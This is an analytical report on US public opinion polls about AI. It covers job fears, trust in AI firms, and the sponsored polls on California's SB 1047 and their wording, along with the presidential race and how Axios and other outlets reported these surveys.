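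Among Americans in Edelman's survey who were less than enthusiastic about AI, only 19% gave as a reason that it "could threaten my job security", while 61% chose possible harm to society. Richard Edelman concluded from similar worldwide figures that resistance to AI was "not tied to future job loss". But the list had no answer for people who feared for other people's jobs, and some of them may have chosen harm to society instead.

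Workers' fear for their own jobs also varied widely by income. In the Heldrich Center's survey, 45% of employed people with household incomes under $50,000 were concerned that their job or occupation would disappear, compared with 18% of those with $100,000 or more. The professionals in the Washington State University survey were therefore probably among the workers least afraid of losing their jobs.

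Pew's Lin and Parker report that 37% of lower-income workers and 26% of upper-income workers expected fewer opportunities for themselves. These figures understate the gap because they are percentages of all workers, including those Pew didn't ask because they hadn't heard of AI in the workplace. That group made up 26% of lower-income workers but only 8% of upper-income workers. Among those Pew asked, the shares were about 50% and 28%.

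### Trust and job fears in 2026

The improvement Gallup found in 2024 has since reversed. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in both 2024 and 2025 and almost back to the 40% of 2023. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from about 23% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27%, still above its 2024 level. Views of AI's harm changed most among adults under 30, with the share who thought it did more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024, below the average for all adults, to 47% in 2026, above the average.

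There is less evidence on trust in AI companies. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) puts Americans' trust in AI technology at 32%, no real change from 30% the year before. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports a three-point fall in the 2026 data that Edelman shared with Semafor, but that figure covers all technology companies, so it can't extend the series that Axios reported.

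Democrats trusted AI technology more than Republicans did in Edelman's 2024 data, but Axios (2026) reported in May that Republicans were now significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. In the Axios Harris reputation scores, OpenAI's lead among Republicans grew from one point in 2024 to 12 points. Edelman and Harris measure different things, so the size of the shift between parties is uncertain. Gallup also found Republicans the most trusting group in 2026, although their trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year.

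Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general. Two pollsters repeated their own questions, so each one's results can be compared over time. Gallup found that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 75% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the next 20 years, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew's lower figures don't show that its respondents were more hopeful, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 14% chose in 2026.

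Fear for one's own job has probably risen too. Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Gallup's February polling showed an uptick in employees' alarm about new technologies replacing their jobs. Other recent figures differ sharply from those from 2024, but the polls asked different questions.

Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, in which 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. The 19-point gap between this figure and YouGov's 34% doesn't show that personal fear rose by that much, because the Ipsos question also covered other members of the household. A worker who feels safe but worries about her husband's job counts towards the 53%. If each partner in a couple had a 30% chance of seeming at risk, independently of the other, the chance that at least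 one did would be 51%. Ipsos also included people without jobs, whom YouGov left out of its question.

Fear also had not fallen since the previous August, when Reuters (2025) reported that 71% of respondents were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". That question was about the whole country.

In January 2026, Axios published an exclusive titled *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs*. The polling firm HarrisX had surveyed 3,048 people for Merit America, a nonprofit that works on job skills. Of those surveyed, 49% thought they could lose their jobs to AI and 56% thought they might have to change jobs because of it, so "most" is true only of changing jobs. Axios also reported that 86% would take part in free training, a useful finding for Merit America given its work on job skills.

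Axios gave the margin of error as ±3.1 points, which the simple formula gives for 1,000 people, not 3,048. Merit America's *Findings on AI, Higher Education, Affordability, and Achieving the American Dream* (2025) explains that the national sample had 1,000 people and the rest were extra interviews in particular states and cities, to which HarrisX gave less weight.

The 49% doesn't form a trend with the similar 45% of lower-income workers who feared for their jobs in the Heldrich Center's 2023 survey. Merit America (2025) defined lower-wage workers as people who personally earned under $50,000, had no more than a bachelor's degree and were working or looking for work. The Heldrich Center grouped employed people by household income, so a part-time worker with a well-paid spouse could be in Merit America's sample but not in the Heldrich Center's lowest income group. The questions also differed,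 since a person can think losing a job is possible without being concerned about it.

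## Did voters want AI regulated, and did SB 1047 or the presidential race show it?

In August 2023, Axios reported an AIPI poll in which 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% didn't. In November, Axios' *Poll* (2023) reported that regulating AI ranked 11th among 15 priorities in Axios' own survey with Morning Consult. The two findings are compatible because people can support a regulatory agency and still rank AI regulation below other priorities.

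The November headline said that AI regulation "is not a priority for Americans", which went a little too far, since 27% called it a top priority and another 33% called it important but a lower priority. The low rank still mattered politically, because politicians can fairly safely ignore a policy that most voters support but few vote on. Axios suggested that Congress might put off decisions on AI until after the 2024 election, but California's legislature went ahead without Congress.

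### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). Their developers would have had to run safety tests and limit any risks they found. The bill targeted "critical harms", which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists as the spread of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, mass-casualty events and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. California's attorney general could have sued developers.

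State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 and amended it heavily on 15 August after advice from the industry, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). His changes included removing the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office to oversee developers. Polls taken before mid-August therefore tested an earlier version of the bill. Both chambers then passed the amended bill by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

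### The polls on SB 1047

Groups with a stake in SB 1047 commissioned, ran or promoted all the polls in the table below. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). YouGov ran a national survey for another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, and published the questions in *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

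The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled Californians in July 2024 and again in August for its *Poll*. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the full July questions. In September, AIPI worked with an opponent of SB 1047 on *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) describes a survey by the firm Bold Decision that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted.

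| Interviews (2024) | Pollster or organiser | Sample | Margin (points) | Phrases from the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | ±3.5 | "catastrophic harm to society"; "reasonable safeguards" | 77% | Not printed |
| 9 July | AIPI, in Future of Life Institute | 1,000 Californians | ±5.2 | "biological weapons"; "red tape" | 59% | 20% |
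| 4–5 August | AI Policy Institute | 1,000 California voters | ±4.9 | Not printed in the announcement | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, in Rosenblatt | 1,005 likely California voters | ±3.1 | "small startup companies"; "state bureaucrats" | 28% | 46% |
| 11–13 September | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | ±3.1 | "catastrophic harm to society"; "reasonable safeguards" | 78% | 12% |
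| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | ±3.5 | "harming open-source AI"; "cyberattacks" | 62% | 25% |

Support in California ranged from 28% to 77%, a gap far too large for sampling error to explain. Many voters probably knew little about the bill, so their answers depended heavily on the description they had just read.

David Binder Research told respondents that the bill would require companies to test powerful AI systems and guard against disasters such as a shutdown of the power grid. It gave no argument against the bill and mentioned no costs. YouGov used nearly the same description four months later. The sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, presented the national result as an echo of the California one in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), but two polls with the same one-sided wording are likely to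 get similar results.

The 80% in that press release comes from a separate question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and had no "not sure" option. When YouGov asked about the bill itself and offered that option, 78% supported it, 12% opposed it and 10% weren't sure. On the sign-or-reject question, the favourable share was only two points higher and the unfavourable share eight points higher, so most of the undecided seem to have leaned towards rejection.

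In its July poll, AIPI told respondents that supporters of the bill worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents expected it to harm innovation and push companies out of California. After hearing this, 59% supported the bill, but only 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for it. Another 15% wanted a vote against, and 38% weren't sure.

The July poll also had evidence of how much the bill mattered to voters. Asked how they would react if their representative supported it, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person and 16% less likely, but 47% said it wouldn't make a difference. The 38% probably overstates the effect on real votes, because AIPI had just asked a dozen questions about AI and none about anything else.

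AIPI designed its August poll partly to test changes to SB 1047 that the AI company Anthropic wanted. The poll found that 56% of voters would keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% would remove it. Wiener removed the division from the bill ten days after the interviews ended.

### The charges of bias

Opponents dismissed the favourable polls because groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or run them. Lovely acknowledged this in *Californians Want Controls on AI* (2024), a Guardian opinion piece that criticised the veto, but argued that the polls showed strong majorities and that support had risen over time.

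The polls are better evidence of majority support than of a rise in support. AIPI's July poll had a margin of error of 5.2 points, which is wide for 1,000 people. By the simple formula, an unweighted random sample of about 355 would be as precise. The increase from 59% in July to 65% in early August could easily be chance, and opposition also rose by five points. A third AIPI poll put support at 70% in late August, and that larger increase since July is harder to dismiss as chance if the third poll's margin was similar.

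AIPI ran the September poll in response to the criticism. Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. They told voters that opponents feared the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt). They also gave the supporters' case about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the poll, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favour.

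Support was lower when respondents got more information. After a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When Colson and Ball named prominent people and groups on each side, such as Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%.

This is the best evidence on what Californians thought of the bill, because an opponent helped word the poll. Some doubt remains because AIPI ran the poll and the main question left out the risk of jobs or companies leaving the state, which may worry ordinary voters more than the future of open-source AI.

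The Chamber's poll relied on those worries. Bold Decision first told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs. It then said that SB 1047 could make small startups pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" and drive companies away, and it gave no argument for the bill. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect on 28 August 2024 that Wiener called this the most "manipulative push poll question" he had ever seen. The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill and pointed to its financial penalties.

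A push poll is a campaign tactic in which callers spread damaging claims while pretending to conduct a survey, with little interest in the answers. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people and reported their answers, so "leading question" is a more accurate charge. The underlying complaint is still sound. Lovely noted that no known model was estimated to have cost $100 million to train, which makes small startups an odd example of whom the bill would affect.

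The question's reference to a new state agency had more basis, because the bill still included the Frontier Model Division during the interviews. Wiener had removed the division by the time the Chamber was promoting the results, just before the final votes.

David Binder Research's question was also one-sided, in the bill's favour, because it left out the objections. But it described the bill fairly accurately, whereas Bold Decision's description of whom the bill covered was misleading.

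The poll results on who should regulate AI also seem to conflict, but many people could consistently prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress didn't act. In Bold Decision's survey, 51% thought the federal government should handle AI safety policy and 25% preferred the states. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal rules. Wiener held both views in Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024), where he said federal standards were often ideal but he doubted Congress would act.

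### What Axios reported about the bill

That story, from 26 June, explained the bill's requirements and quoted a letter from about 140 startup founders who opposed it. The story cited no poll, and neither did two later Axios pieces, the explainer *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (28 August) and *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (30 September).

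The explainer covered the August amendments well, but for opinion it relied on Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk, several politicians and a letter from industry groups that Axios had seen first. It also quoted a policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed the bill. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had publicised AIPI's July poll five weeks earlier, so at least one of Axios' interviewees worked for a group that could have supplied polling. The veto story also relied on statements from companies, politicians and a campaign group.

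Axios is not known to have reported any of the polls in the table, but it covered the bill in more than these three stories. On 25 July, for example, it published the exclusive *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024). The three stories can't show that Axios had a policy of ignoring polls on the bill, and it had built two exclusives on AIPI's data the year before.

Interested groups were behind all of the polls, which was a reasonable ground for leaving them out, but such groups were also behind the letters that Axios quoted. Axios headlined its explainer with the claim that the bill had "divided the tech world". AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reported that 64% of voters working in tech supported the bill and 17% opposed it. Those workers can only have been a small part of a sample of 1,000, so the figures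 are rough, but they suggest that the division Axios described was mainly among companies and their leaders.

Fortune's veto story, unlike Axios', included a poll number. Brice wrote that YouGov had found nearly 80% of voters nationally in favour. The story didn't mention that a co-sponsor had commissioned the survey or that the question gave only one side, both of which readers needed to know to judge the figure.

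### AI in the presidential race

The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI* reports that 76% of voters preferred a candidate who would regulate AI because of its risks, while 24% preferred one who would leave it alone because of its economic benefits. It gives the interview date as 15 January without a year but calls Joe Biden and Donald Trump the likely nominees, so the poll dates from 2024.

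The 76% figure is weak evidence about the presidential race. AIPI asked about a candidate "running in their district", so people were picturing someone like a member of Congress. The two shares add up to 100%, which suggests "not sure" wasn't an option. The hypothetical candidates also differed only on AI, whereas real ones differ on abortion, taxes and much else.

When AIPI asked which presidential candidate voters trusted more on AI, 32% chose Biden, 29% chose Trump, 3% trusted both equally and 36% weren't sure. The margin of error was 5.1 points, so neither man had a clear lead. Among independents, 49% weren't sure. Biden left the race in July, so the answers can't show how voters compared Trump with Kamala Harris.

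Axios is not known to have reported this poll. Its closest earlier story was the AIPI exclusive of September 2023, in which Axios wrote that "wannabe presidential candidates" were promoting plans for AI regulation that didn't always match what voters wanted. That story graded policy proposals and gave no figures on the candidates.

Better evidence on regulation came from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) surveyed 3,610 registered voters online from 16 to 23 February. Respondents read a briefing on each proposal and judged strong arguments for and against it before giving a final recommendation. Experts on both sides had checked the text.

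In the end, 74% favoured a new federal agency for AI, including 68% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. An 81% majority supported government testing of AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Most respondents had found four of the five arguments against such testing convincing. They supported it despite seeing real drawbacks, which is stronger evidence of support than agreement with a proposal that seems to have none.

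The 74% support for an agency is well above the 56% in AIPI's 2023 poll, but 30% of AIPI's respondents answered neither yes nor no. Among those who did, 80% were in favour. A briefing probably leads some undecided people to choose a side, so the gap between the two polls may overstate the difference in opinion.

The Maryland survey has limits too. Its respondents came from opt-in panels and had just read a briefing on AI, which most voters will never do. The briefing compared testing AI with testing new drugs, a familiar and fairly popular kind of regulation. The testing proposal concerned programs that make decisions about individuals, whereas SB 1047 concerned catastrophes caused by the largest models. Kull and colleagues also didn't ask whether AI would affect anyone's vote.

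Support for regulation was still high in 2026. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent. That suggests more urgency than Axios found in 2023, but Fox used a rating question, so the results aren't directly comparable.

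### The TechNet poll and the Fathom poll

On 16 December 2024, Axios reported TechNet's poll to Axios Pro subscribers as a sign that opinion on AI was "not all doom and gloom". In the poll, 62% supported AI companies and the government working together to advance "responsible AI development".

The full results in Morning Consult (2024) show that this has little to do with regulation. TechNet's pollster asked about five forms of government involvement under the heading of working together. Four were voluntary, such as AI companies helping government employees learn to use AI or testing tools for public services, and support for these ranged from 60% to 65%. None of the five questions was about whether the government should require companies to test their models or pay for harm they cause.

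The one measure that wasn't voluntary was a ban on exporting AI products to hostile countries, which 62% supported and 16% opposed. TechNet and Axios both presented the ban as an example of cooperation, even though it would restrict companies. Because it targeted foreign rivals, it fitted with the poll's other questions about competitiveness and national security.

TechNet made a plainer mistake in the heading of its press release (TechNet, 2024), which stated that 77% of adults believe technology is needed to solve global problems. According to Morning Consult's memo, 69% agreed that society needs technology to solve its problems, while 77% agreed that technology has a positive impact on the world. Axios used neither figure.

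AIPI frames its questions around the dangers of AI. In 2023 it found that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, and that 72% preferred to slow down its development while 8% preferred to speed it up. In a 2024 poll that AIPI gave to TIME, a large majority doubted that the US should compete with China by racing ahead without domestic rules. TechNet found that 62% expected AI to improve the country's ability to compete.

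The same person could agree with the majority on every question. She might expect AI to help American industry, welcome a project between AI companies and a public health agency, and also want a law requiring those companies to test their products. TechNet would report her as an optimist and AIPI as a supporter of strict rules. Both would describe her answers accurately, but treating either set of answers as her whole opinion would be misleading.

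Each sponsor's choice of questions also suits its politics. TechNet (2025) later reported that 75% of poll respondents wanted a single national policy on AI development. OpenAI had used a similar argument against SB 1047, saying that state laws would create a confusing patchwork.

Fathom tried to deal with the problem by asking people about downsides. In its survey, which Axios reported as an exclusive in March 2026, 2,036 people rated principles for a good future with AI, reconsidered them with a downside attached, and then chose between competing aims. According to Axios' headline, Americans wanted guardrails but resisted "key trade-offs". Support for international cooperation, the main example, dropped from 47% to 34% when it would require the US to give up some control.

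The headline is true of that example but not of the survey as a whole. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, support for rules "barely moved" when the trade-offs affected companies or innovation. Verification of AI products was important to 86% even if it slowed innovation, and accountability for harm was important to 87% even if it exposed companies to lawsuits. Agreement weakened mainly when the trade-off was giving up American leadership or control. Axios did quote the researchers as saying that the top priorities held up when people saw the trade-offs, but the headline didn't reflect this.

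Wording affected answers even on the question of control. When Fathom asked people to choose between international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental tasks) and full US control of its own path, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Support for coordination was 34% in Axios' example, although both questions implied that the US would lose some control.

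Fathom has an interest in the answers. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported that the group works with state legislatures on governance models, including independent organisations that would verify AI systems. The March 2026 story called Fathom an "AI governance nonprofit" and reported that people trusted independent experts more than politicians or technology companies to set guardrails, but it did not mention that Fathom promotes a role for such experts.
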